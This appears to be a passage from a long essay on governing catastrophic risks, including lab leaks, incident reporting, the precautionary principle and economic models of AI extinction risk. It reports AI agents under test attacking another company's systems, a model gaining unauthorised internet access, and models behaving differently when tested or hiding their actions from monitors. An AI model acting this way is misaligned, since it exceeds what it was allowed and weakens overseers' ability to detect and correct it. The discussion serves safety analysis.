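Small accidents at least show that a safety failure can progress from an initial mistake to actual harm. The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003, and within a year the virus had infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. In Singapore, a student studying West Nile virus used a sample contaminated with SARS virus. In Taiwan, a scientist cleaned up a spill without proper protection. In Beijing, two researchers fell ill at an institute where staff were handling SARS virus that they wrongly believed they had killed. One infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people.

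A risk estimate based on sealed cabinets and trained staff can easily leave out routes like these. In Singapore and Beijing, people caught the virus while doing work they did not think exposed them to it. The accidents also led China to issue national rules on laboratory safety in 2004 and Singapore to pass a law on dangerous pathogens in 2005.

The small number of deaths is much less informative, because people with SARS spread it mostly after they are visibly ill, which gave health officials time to trace and isolate their contacts. A virus that spreads before symptoms appear could escape through the same mistake and be impossible to contain.

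In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out among livestock on farms near Pirbright in southern England. The virus was a laboratory strain that a research institute and a vaccine manufacturer both worked with at a nearby site. Investigators concluded that it had probably leaked from old drains into the soil and left the site on the wheels of lorries. The people responsible for the site had known that the drains were in poor condition but had not agreed on who would pay to replace them.

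The outbreak reached eight farms and exposed a conflict of interest, because the ministry that licensed and inspected the site also paid for much of its research. The government later transferred inspections to the national workplace safety regulator. The fault came to light without a deadly human pandemic, and it could have existed at any laboratory inspected by its funder.

### Reporting what went wrong

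Even a clear lesson can't help people who never hear it. In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but a crew at another airline never heard about it. Six weeks after the near miss, in December, that crew made the same mistake on the same approach. Their plane hit the mountain, and 92 people died.

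The United States responded by setting up a confidential reporting system in 1976. Pilots send their reports to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator, and NASA removes their names. The regulator normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots need this protection because they are often reporting their own mistakes. An LSE Blogs review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* credits such rules with getting people to report errors in an industry sensitive to misconduct.

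Near-miss reports can fall even when safety is getting worse. Madsen studied faults on two decades of uncrewed NASA missions and found that staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency put less emphasis on safety, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). A fall in reports may therefore mean that an organisation has become safer, or that it has stopped looking for near misses.

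Investigators also need a way to decide which reports matter. LSE's *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) raises the possible dangers of reacting to every weak signal. *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* explains that, for American nuclear regulators, an event at a reactor counts as a near miss if it raises the risk of core damage enough for them to send an inspection team. This works because engineers have models of how a reactor core can fail. There is no comparable model of how humans might lose control of an AI system, so it is harder to say which odd behaviour deserves an inspection.

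Few countries collect such reports for AI. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Only about a quarter had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. About 40 per cent had such arrangements for responding to incidents and reviewing them afterwards, and two-thirds had them for monitoring risks. So a government may well notice that something has gone wrong but have no routine for finding out why or telling others.

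### Exercises and tests before release

Governments can also rehearse a disaster. In October 2016, about 950 British officials and health workers took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe influenza pandemic. They concluded that the country's plans could not cope with such a pandemic and that social care was a particular weakness. Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry found in 2024 that the government had failed to act on much of what it learned from the exercise, partly because it had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union.

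Another limit of exercises is that participants can rehearse only what the organisers imagine. British planners expected influenza and gave little thought to stopping a new virus through mass testing and quarantine. International exercises can at least show whether countries share information quickly enough, which the World Health Organization (WHO) tried to find out with Polaris II, a simulated outbreak in April 2026. For AI, fewer than 30 per cent of the countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed had stable arrangements for sharing warnings across borders and holding joint exercises.

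AI developers can go further and test directly for dangerous capabilities. Before releasing a model, they can check whether it helps a novice with steps towards a biological weapon, or whether it can break into a computer network. In 2025, several companies added safeguards when their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons, a rare case of people taking precautions before any accident. Biologists have less room to test directly, because finding out whether a virus could become more contagious may mean making one that is, which is what the dispute over the ferret experiments was about.

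Tests reveal only the failures that someone thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed. Bengio and colleagues write that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A good result may therefore show little more than how a model behaves when it is being tested.

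### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks starting in late July and announced the pause on August 18. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* specifies that the pause covered reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

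According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company also changed its rules so that automated monitors had to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the run.

On September 20, a research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, concluded that the August measures had been insufficient. OpenAI again halted training of its most capable models, and on October 23 it announced that training had resumed, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Under the rules OpenAI set out in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier models train without any live internet connection, and a central system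 can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

This resembles the Comet's history, in which the first repairs missed the cause and another failure led to better repairs. For now, failures of this kind seem to meet the conditions that made aviation safer. Society has survived them, they have been frequent enough to study (OpenAI admitted to dozens more after the Hugging Face attack), and OpenAI could work out what had happened. The mistakes also hurt the company, which lost weeks of work on its most valuable product.

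However, OpenAI was investigating itself and decided when its own repairs were good enough, whereas airlines do not close the investigations into their own crashes. Kahn reports that Transluce, an outside research firm, had found signs of another possible attack by an OpenAI agent on the same September weekend, and that OpenAI had not responded to questions about it. More importantly, the method depends on people noticing each failure while they can still stop it. A model better at hiding its actions could leave investigators with fewer incidents to study when they most needed them.

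### When a small disaster leads to reform

Some people who expect little from governments today place their hopes in a "warning shot", a disaster bad enough to force action but small enough to survive. Past epidemics suggest that such disasters do lead to action, mostly in places that suffered directly. After SARS killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003, the government set up a central command for epidemics. South Korea ran short of tests during a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a related disease, that killed 38 people there. It then changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. Both countries responded to COVID-19 much faster than most. Britain had only a handful of SARS cases and no deaths, and it kept planning for influenza.

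These reforms followed an identifiable failure that a government could fix by itself. A mild disaster without such a failure may leave a country less prepared for the next one. The 2009 influenza pandemic killed far fewer people than officials had feared, and critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger. The United States handed out much of its emergency stock of protective masks that year and largely failed to replace them, so it was short of masks in 2020.

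A shock can also lead governments to do the wrong thing. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Congress reasonably tightened controls on dangerous pathogens, but the government also paid for a large expansion of the laboratories that work with them. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at one of the army's biodefence laboratories, although an independent panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. If the FBI was right, the government had responded to an insider's attack by giving many more people access to dangerous pathogens. Congress's auditors warned in 2009 that the growing number of laboratories raised the overall risk of an accident.

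COVID-19 was a much larger test of the hope for a warning shot. The WHO estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. WHO members then gave its director-general the power to declare a "pandemic emergency", and in May 2025 they adopted a pandemic agreement but left the hardest question, how to share virus samples and vaccines, to a later annex. Meanwhile, more than half of US states passed laws restricting the powers of health officials. In 2025 the US government cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that scientists had developed fastest during the pandemic, and in January 2026 the country left the WHO.

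Some of the state laws answered real complaints about closed schools and churches, so they weren't simply a failure to learn. But the pandemic produced no agreement on what had gone wrong, and governments drew opposite lessons. Disease monitoring also remains a problem. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat COVID-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in America's monitoring systems. They were still proposing how to build better ones in August 2026.

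The AI incidents of 2026 quickly led to proposals. By August, American lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A power to shut systems down would be useful only if somebody noticed the danger in time, and better incident reporting would help with that.

A simple calculation shows how far anyone should rely on a warning shot. Suppose that small disasters happen at a rate *a* and existential ones at a rate *b*, and that each small disaster has a chance *r* of bringing about reforms that end the danger. The chance that reform comes first is

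*ar* / (*ar* + *b*)

If small disasters are ten times as frequent as existential ones, and one in five leads to adequate reform, the chance that reform comes first is 2/3, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the existential catastrophe does. The real numbers are unknown, and small disasters may have different causes from large ones, in which case we would learn even less from them. But governments can influence *r* by drafting good rules before a disaster and agreeing in advance who will investigate it. If half of all small disasters led to adequate reform, the chance that catastrophe came first would fall from one in three to one in six.

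## The precautionary principle and other rules for deciding

A government that regulates a technology before it causes a disaster has to decide how strict to be while nobody knows how dangerous the technology is. The best-known guidance is the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm. Almost everyone accepts the mildest of these rules, but the strictest may be impossible to follow.

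### Weak, strong and catastrophe-only versions

The standard weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". It does not specify which measures they should take, and the word "cost-effective" allows them to consider the expense.

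In 1998 a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread in Wisconsin and agreed on a stronger version of the principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. Unlike the Rio version, it does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the precautions to be cost-effective. It also moves the burden of proof from the public to "the proponent of an activity". The Rio version lets a regulator restrict a suspect pesticide without proof that it is harmful, while the Wingspread version requires the manufacturer to make the case that it is safe.

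The strictness of the precautionary principle depends on what the manufacturer must prove, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). The strictest version he surveys, taken from Richard Stewart, would prohibit any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its supporters could show that it presents "no appreciable risk".

Other versions apply only to catastrophes. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) keep the burden of proof on innovators, who must show with near-certainty that an action is safe, but only if it could cause irreversible harm throughout a whole system, such as human extinction. They leave everything else to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) proposes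 a looser rule of taking special precautions against the worst case whenever a catastrophe is possible.

### The paralysis objection

Sunstein objects that the strong version "leads in no direction at all", because restrictions create risks too. A regulator who demands long trials of a new drug protects some patients from side effects but lets others die waiting for it. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. When the United States tried to ban asbestos, some of the likely substitutes also caused cancer. A rule against every step that might do serious harm would forbid both an activity and its restriction. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they focus on one danger at a time, usually a new and man-made one, and overlook the benefits they would lose.

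Limiting the rule to catastrophes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) describes how catastrophe could follow either from spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet or from not doing so. If a war or pandemic halted the spraying, the planet would warm suddenly when societies were least able to cope, and Baum thinks the combination could even cause extinction. Without the spraying, global warming might eventually make much of the world's land too hot and humid for humans to survive without air conditioning. A rule against risking catastrophe would therefore forbid both spraying and not spraying.

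Requiring a minimum standard of evidence does not help if both dangers meet it. The philosopher Daniel Steel makes this point in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* and offers a different solution, which he calls proportionality and divides into two parts. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

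Steel's climate change example shows how the test works. Warming could severely harm many millions of people, which he counts as a catastrophe. An effective carbon tax would cost an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent of world output by 2050, which is a lot of money but not a catastrophe. A rule against risking catastrophe therefore supports the tax and doesn't also count against it.

In Baum's case, however, neither spraying nor refusing passes the test, so Steel avoids the contradiction only by giving no answer. Officials could raise the standard of evidence until only one danger met it, but then their choice of standard would determine the answer. A review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that he never properly defines "catastrophic" or "irreversible". It also objects that he brings in precaution when scientists judge the evidence,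 when governments choose a rule, and when regulators apply it, so the same possible harm may be counted three times.

### Repeated risks of ruin

Taleb and colleagues answer the charge of paralysis by separating ruin from ordinary loss. Someone who crosses a road carelessly risks one life, and the mistake does not spread. A gambler who loses half a fortune can win it back, but one who loses everything has to stop playing. If each gamble carries an independent probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* gambles is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of ruin is

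1 − (1 − p)^n

If each gamble carries the same independent chance *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* gambles is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Because 1 − *p* is less than one, this approaches zero as *n* grows, so the chance of ruin approaches 1. If *p* is one in 10,000, the chance of ruin is 9.5 per cent after 1,000 gambles, 63 per cent after 10,000 and 99.3 per cent after 50,000.

This is a good argument against approving small risks of extinction one at a time without adding them up. But it doesn't follow that society must treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable", as Taleb and colleagues conclude. A single gamble with a one in 10,000 chance of ruin is still very likely to turn out well. The formula also assumes that the risk never falls. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after, the total over all future time stays below 2 per cent.

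Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so that any chance of it outweighs any benefit. This brings back the paralysis, because almost any policy has some remote chance of contributing to extinction. If every option has infinite expected harm, the calculation gives the same result for a one-in-a-billion risk as for an even chance. They avoid this by treating everyday risks as practically zero, arguing that life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations.

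They then had to decide which risks to take seriously, and their choices were controversial. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed with wild plants, but not small-scale nuclear power, whose damage stays local. They considered it enough that harm from the crops could spread, even if no one could specify the harm. That standard is very easy to meet, since most living things can spread. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, remarks that modified crops and nuclear power now look "badly out of date" as examples of where to apply such arguments.

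### One choice under four rules

Suppose a government must decide whether to approve the release of an engineered microbe. The microbe would prevent 2,000 deaths a year for ten years, or 20,000 in all. There is also a 1 in 100,000 chance that it would kill a billion people, and nobody could recall it once it was released. Four common rules lead to different decisions.

| Rule | Calculation | Decision |
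|---|---|---|
| Expected value: choose the best average outcome | 20,000 lives saved, less 10,000 expected deaths | Approve |
| Maximin: choose the option with the least bad worst case | A billion deaths if approved, 20,000 if refused | Refuse |
| Ceiling: allow no more than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe | The risk is ten times too high | Refuse |
| Keeping options open: run a one-year trial that would reveal the danger | 18,000 lives saved by waiting, 10,000 by approving now | Wait, then approve if the microbe is safe |

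If the chance of disaster were one in ten million, the expected deaths would fall to 100. The microbe would pass the ceiling, and a trial would no longer be worthwhile, because a year's delay would lead to 2,000 deaths while preventing only 100 expected deaths. Only maximin would still require the government to refuse, even if the chance were one in a trillion.

A ceiling is useful because officials can announce it in advance. The American food regulator, for example, limited the cancer risk from food additives to one in a million. But a ceiling doesn't account for benefits. A one-in-a-million ceiling would permit a microbe that saved only 100 lives but had a one-in-two-million chance of killing a billion people, which amounts to 500 expected deaths.

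In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of keeping options open when deciding whether to develop wild land. A government that preserves a valley this year can still build on it next year, but it can't undo the building afterwards. In the microbe example, approving at once has an expected gain of 10,000 lives, while waiting a year without learning anything has an expected gain of 8,000. Running the trial during that year raises the gain to 18,000, so the information is worth 10,000 lives. Even an unreliable trial would justify the delay if it had more than a one-in-five chance of detecting a lethal microbe and never raised a false alarm. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) recommends giving something up to keep this kind of option open when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is. The argument works only if someone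 uses the time to learn and the trial itself is safe.

Maximin looks absurd in the microbe example partly because the example gives a probability. Defenders of maximin intend it for Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but don't know how likely they are. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable when someone choosing has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be credible.

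Under those conditions the choice is easy. Sunstein observes that anyone would accept a small loss to avoid a possible catastrophe, but that real precautions usually involve large losses. Steel adds that several rules agree with maximin in Gardiner's easy case, so that case doesn't show which rule to follow when the losses are larger.

Cautious rules can also conflict with one another. In one of Sunstein's examples, the first option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, while the second has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. A regulator following maximin picks the first because its worst outcome is less bad. Another cautious rule, minimax regret, is to minimise the largest amount by which the result could fall short of the best available. If both options turn out well or badly together, the first could fall short by 5 and the second by 1, so a regulator following this rule picks the second.

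Sunstein himself thinks officials can compare the sizes of the gains and losses even when they can't estimate probabilities. He would use maximin when one worst case is far worse than the other and avoiding it does not mean giving up very large benefits. He also thinks officials are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities and can more often give a range. In the microbe example, they would need to know only whether the chance of disaster was above or below one in 50,000, the point at which expected deaths equal the lives saved.

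### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The microbe could kill at most a billion people. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, asked what happens to an expected-value calculation when nobody knows how bad the worst case could be. His answer, which he called the "dismal theorem", rests on two assumptions.

One factor is risk aversion. Losing $1,000 hurts a poor person more than a rich one. Economists often represent this with a formula such as −1/C for the welfare a person gets from consuming an amount C. If normal consumption is 1, welfare is −1. It drops to −10 if consumption falls to a tenth and to −100 if it falls to a hundredth, and it keeps falling without limit as consumption approaches zero.

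The other is a "fat tail", which means that extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse. On a bell curve of known width, extremes become rare very quickly. But scientists have to estimate the width from limited data, so they must allow that the true curve may be much wider. Averaging over all possible widths produces a fat tail, and no finite amount of data removes it entirely.

Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance that consumption falls to a tenth, a 1-in-1,000 chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 1-in-10,000 chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. Multiplying each probability by the welfare in that case gives

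−10/100 − 100/1,000 − 1,000/10,000 − … = −0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 − …

Each disaster is ten times less likely than the one before but ten times worse, so the terms never shrink and the expected loss has no limit. If each were a hundred times less likely but still ten times worse, the terms would be −0.1, −0.01, −0.001 and so on, and the total would stay near −0.11. Weitzman's full result is that the amount a society should give up today to secure one extra unit of future consumption also has no limit.

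William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. He pointed out that a society with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small its chance of hitting the Earth, but nobody behaves like that. If welfare stops falling at some very low level of consumption, the expected loss is finite.

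Weitzman accepted that a real analysis needs a cap on the loss, but noted that the answer then depends heavily on where the cap is set. In the example above, stopping the fall in welfare at a thousandth of normal consumption gives a total of about −0.3, and stopping it at a millionth gives about −0.6. No one has data on how bad life would be at either level.

The maximum loss from extinction depends on whether future people are counted. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If the loss includes future people, Sagan's figure of 500 trillion lives raises the expected loss to 500 million lives, about 60,000 times as many.

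### Tiny chances of enormous losses

When the stakes are large enough, even a minute probability can dominate a decision. With 500 trillion lives at stake, a measure that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would be worth 500 lives in expectation. A government that maximised expected value would choose it over a hospital certain to save 400. Anyone could then make a rival measure seem better still by describing an even larger loss. Philosophers call this problem "fanaticism".

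A simple remedy is to ignore any probability below some threshold. But if the threshold were one in a million, a government could approve a thousand projects that each fell just short of it, and together they would carry a risk of nearly one in a thousand.

The problem goes beyond the choice of threshold, as the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed with a chain of gambles. Suppose it is always worth accepting a 1 per cent cut in the chance of success in return for a vastly larger prize. After 1,000 such trades, a certain benefit has become a 1-in-23,000 chance of an unimaginably large one, and further trades shrink the chance towards zero. Someone who rejects that result must either refuse one of the trades, although it offers an enormous gain for a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. All three options are hard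 to accept, so a cleverer formula would not easily solve the problem of fanaticism.

Many writers on precaution settle for a test of scientific plausibility. Beckstead and Ord require a baseline level of plausibility, Gardiner asks for credible threats, and Sunstein includes a minimum threshold even in the strong version of the principle, which he attacks. According to Sunstein, the European Commission's guidelines require officials to identify the possible harm and evaluate the evidence scientifically before they invoke the principle. The test excludes invented threats because the person making the claim has to explain how the disaster would happen. Teller could explain how a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and other physicists could check the mechanism. The test is less useful when a mechanism is plausible but very unlikely, and it can fail when scientists have missed something,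 as the designers of Castle Bravo missed the contribution of lithium-7.

The main dangers in this field are not so improbable. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1 per cent, and people routinely insure against much smaller losses that are less likely than that. Tiny probabilities matter more in judging individual projects, because each may change the total risk only slightly.

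### Recent arguments about AI and biotechnology

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law requires states to regulate the risk that AI will cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about whether the risk exists. The paper bases this duty on the precautionary principle and human rights law together. It argues that the principle has spread from environmental treaties into public health and biotechnology, and is now a general principle of international law. Human rights law also obliges states to protect life.

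The first step is open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a World Trade Organization panel that in 2006 found no authoritative international ruling recognising precaution as general or customary law. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only "a trend" in that direction. Even if a court accepted the whole argument, a duty modelled on the Rio Declaration would leave states much freedom to choose which measures to take.

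Opponents of AI regulation mostly argue that the threat is implausible or the precautions too burdensome. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said that a Californian bill on advanced AI would force developers to write "speculative fiction". Sunstein takes the danger more seriously, but warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He still accepts strong protective measures where the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he is willing to risk taking too many precautions.

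*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) instead applies the precautionary principle to the possibility that AI systems have interests that matter morally. It proposes institutional safeguards for systems that pursue goals on their own and show certain other traits. If such safeguards made it harder to switch off or alter a system, they would add to the danger that worries Druzin and colleagues. This is a new form of Sunstein's objection, since the same principle would support both tighter control of AI and limits on that control. The paper partly guards against this by requiring that inaction be riskier than the proposed measures, but someone has to compare the two risks to apply that condition.

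Biotechnology offers an easier case. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. The scientists wanted nobody to make them unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to try. The case comes close to meeting Gardiner's conditions, because researchers can make useful mirror-image molecules, including possible drugs, without building a whole organism. Developers of frontier AI can't separate the benefits from the danger as easily, because the general abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones that make it useful.

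## How much risk economic models accept in exchange for growth

The world would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria, but slowing AI could delay medical advances and economic growth. Several economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much risk those gains would justify. Their answers range from almost none to a 97 per cent chance of human extinction, and a few assumptions account for most of the difference.

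### The value of removing the danger

An estimate from 2014 leaves out the benefits of technology and asks only what it would be worth to remove the danger. The Future of Humanity Institute started from the world's output at the time, about $70 trillion a year. It assumed no growth and a discount rate of 3 per cent, which means that output counts for about 3 per cent less with each year of delay. Dividing 70 by 0.03 gives a present value of more than $2,000 trillion for all future output. Participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 had put the chance of a technological catastrophe within a century at more than 10 per cent, or roughly 0.1 per cent a year. If a catastrophe destroyed a tenth of the value of civilisation, the expected loss each year would be

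0.1% × 10% × $2,000 trillion = $200 billion

The brief valued removing the whole danger at about $200 billion a year, or about 0.3 per cent of world output. A programme that removed a tenth of the danger would therefore be worth $20 billion a year. The estimate would more than triple if output grew by 2 per cent a year, and would roughly halve with a discount rate of 6 per cent. It counts only economic losses, so it is low for anyone who also cares about the deaths.

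### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, put the benefits into the calculation. He imagined an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) < g

Here g is the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, and v(c) the value of a year of life at consumption level c, measured in years of consumption. By standard American estimates, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption. A 1 per cent risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain.

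As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. Society should switch the AI off once the value of life, v(c), reaches 10, and the timing depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. The value of life then rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before v(c) reaches 10, which takes 40 years. With a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent, so the best policy in this case carries a 33 per cent chance of extinction.

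That result is sensitive to the assumed risk. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, it would be equivalent to losing 12 per cent of consumption, and the best choice would be never to switch the AI on.

The answer also changes if people are more averse to risk, which economists measure with a number, γ, that equals 1 for logarithmic utility. At γ = 2, welfare follows the −1/C formula from Weitzman's example plus a constant, so it has an upper limit. Consumption then needs to grow by only 57 per cent before v(c) reaches 10, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of about 4 per cent. At γ = 3, the best policy lasts about two and a half years and carries a risk of about 2 per cent.

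In another version of the model, the danger comes all at once when people start using the AI. If γ is 2, ordinary growth of 2 per cent makes the future worth 325 years of today's consumption. Growth of 10 per cent raises this to 342, so using the AI is worthwhile only if the risk is below 1 − 325/342, or about 5 per cent. Even infinite consumption would raise the value only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7 per cent. With 10 per cent growth, the limit is 35 per cent when utility is almost logarithmic and 1.9 per cent when γ is 3.

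Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does. If the AI also halved the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, the acceptable risk would rise from 5 to 29 per cent at γ = 2 and from 1.9 to about 27 per cent at γ = 3. Extra consumption adds little to a rich person's welfare, but an extra year of life is still worth a great deal. The model also values a life saved from cancer the same as a life saved from an AI catastrophe.

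In Jones's model, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people feel otherwise and would accept less risk. As the discount rate falls, meaning that the future counts for more, the acceptable risk shrinks towards zero if AI brings only wealth. But in one of his examples, it exceeds 90 per cent if AI also halves mortality.

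In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones remarks that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Very poor people might also accept more risk than rich ones, because extra consumption would help them more.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much it is worth spending to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, this comes to more than 5 per cent of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response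 to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

But $100,000 is the value of complete protection, and money may buy only a little. In Jones's main example, there is a 1 per cent risk of extinction ten years from now, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part, lowering the risk to 0.75 per cent. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. Spending nothing is best only if, approximately,

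ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the share of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years of spending, and W is the value, in years of GDP, of removing all the avoidable risk. In the main example their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It would fall below 1 if the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, or if spending were one-fifth as effective.

Because nobody knows the true numbers, Jones ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, such as a risk between 0 and 2 per cent. The spending justified by the model averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. Spending at least 1 per cent of GDP was justified in 65 per cent of the runs, and no spending was justified in 33 per cent. When he gave some weight to future generations, the share of runs that justified at least 1 per cent rose to 84 per cent. These shares depend on the ranges he chose,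 so they aren't the probability that spending at least 1 per cent is justified.

The large spending figures also conflict with the value-of-life calculation behind them. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The model appears to count the lost consumption for one year, although people would bear it for ten. Correcting this would remove T from the condition. The product in the main example would then be 0.3, and it would be best to spend nothing. With a risk of 5 per cent, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the product would be 1.5 and spending would be worthwhile.

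A smaller programme is much easier to defend. In slides from August 2025, Jones said that spending $100 billion, a third of 1 per cent of American GDP, was straightforward to justify. Valued at $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the benefit would match the $100 billion cost if the programme lowered the risk by 3 in 100,000. It is hard to know whether a particular programme would achieve that.

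### Whether standing still is safe

In Jones's first paper, a society that does without AI faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that this is wrong if dangerous technologies already exist, because stopping would leave people living with them indefinitely. They therefore look at the total risk over all time. The chance that humanity survives is

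S = e^(−X)

where X is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet, added up over the whole future.

Some risk builds up for as long as a society stays at a given level of technology, as with a nuclear arsenal that might go off in any year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk. Suppose a society spends 100 years at a stage where state risk is 0.2 per cent a year, and then invents something that ends the danger. Its chance of surviving that stage is 82 per cent. If technology advanced twice as fast, the stage would last 50 years and the chance would be 90 per cent. If the society stopped advancing and stayed there for 1,000 years, the chance would be only 14 per cent.

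Other dangers come from the advance itself, such as the first test of a new kind of weapon. If each advance carries a fixed transition risk, moving faster brings that risk forward without changing the total. But haste can make each advance more dangerous. Suppose that, at normal speed, experiments during the dangerous stage add 0.05 to X, and that doubling the speed makes them four times as dangerous per year. The stage then lasts half as long, so the experiments' contribution doubles to 0.1.

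In this example, X is 0.25 at normal speed, 0.20 at double speed and 0.25 again at four times the speed. Doubling the speed is therefore safest, and quadrupling it is no safer than normal speed. According to a passage from the newest version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), transition risk can make the safest growth rate finite, but that rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

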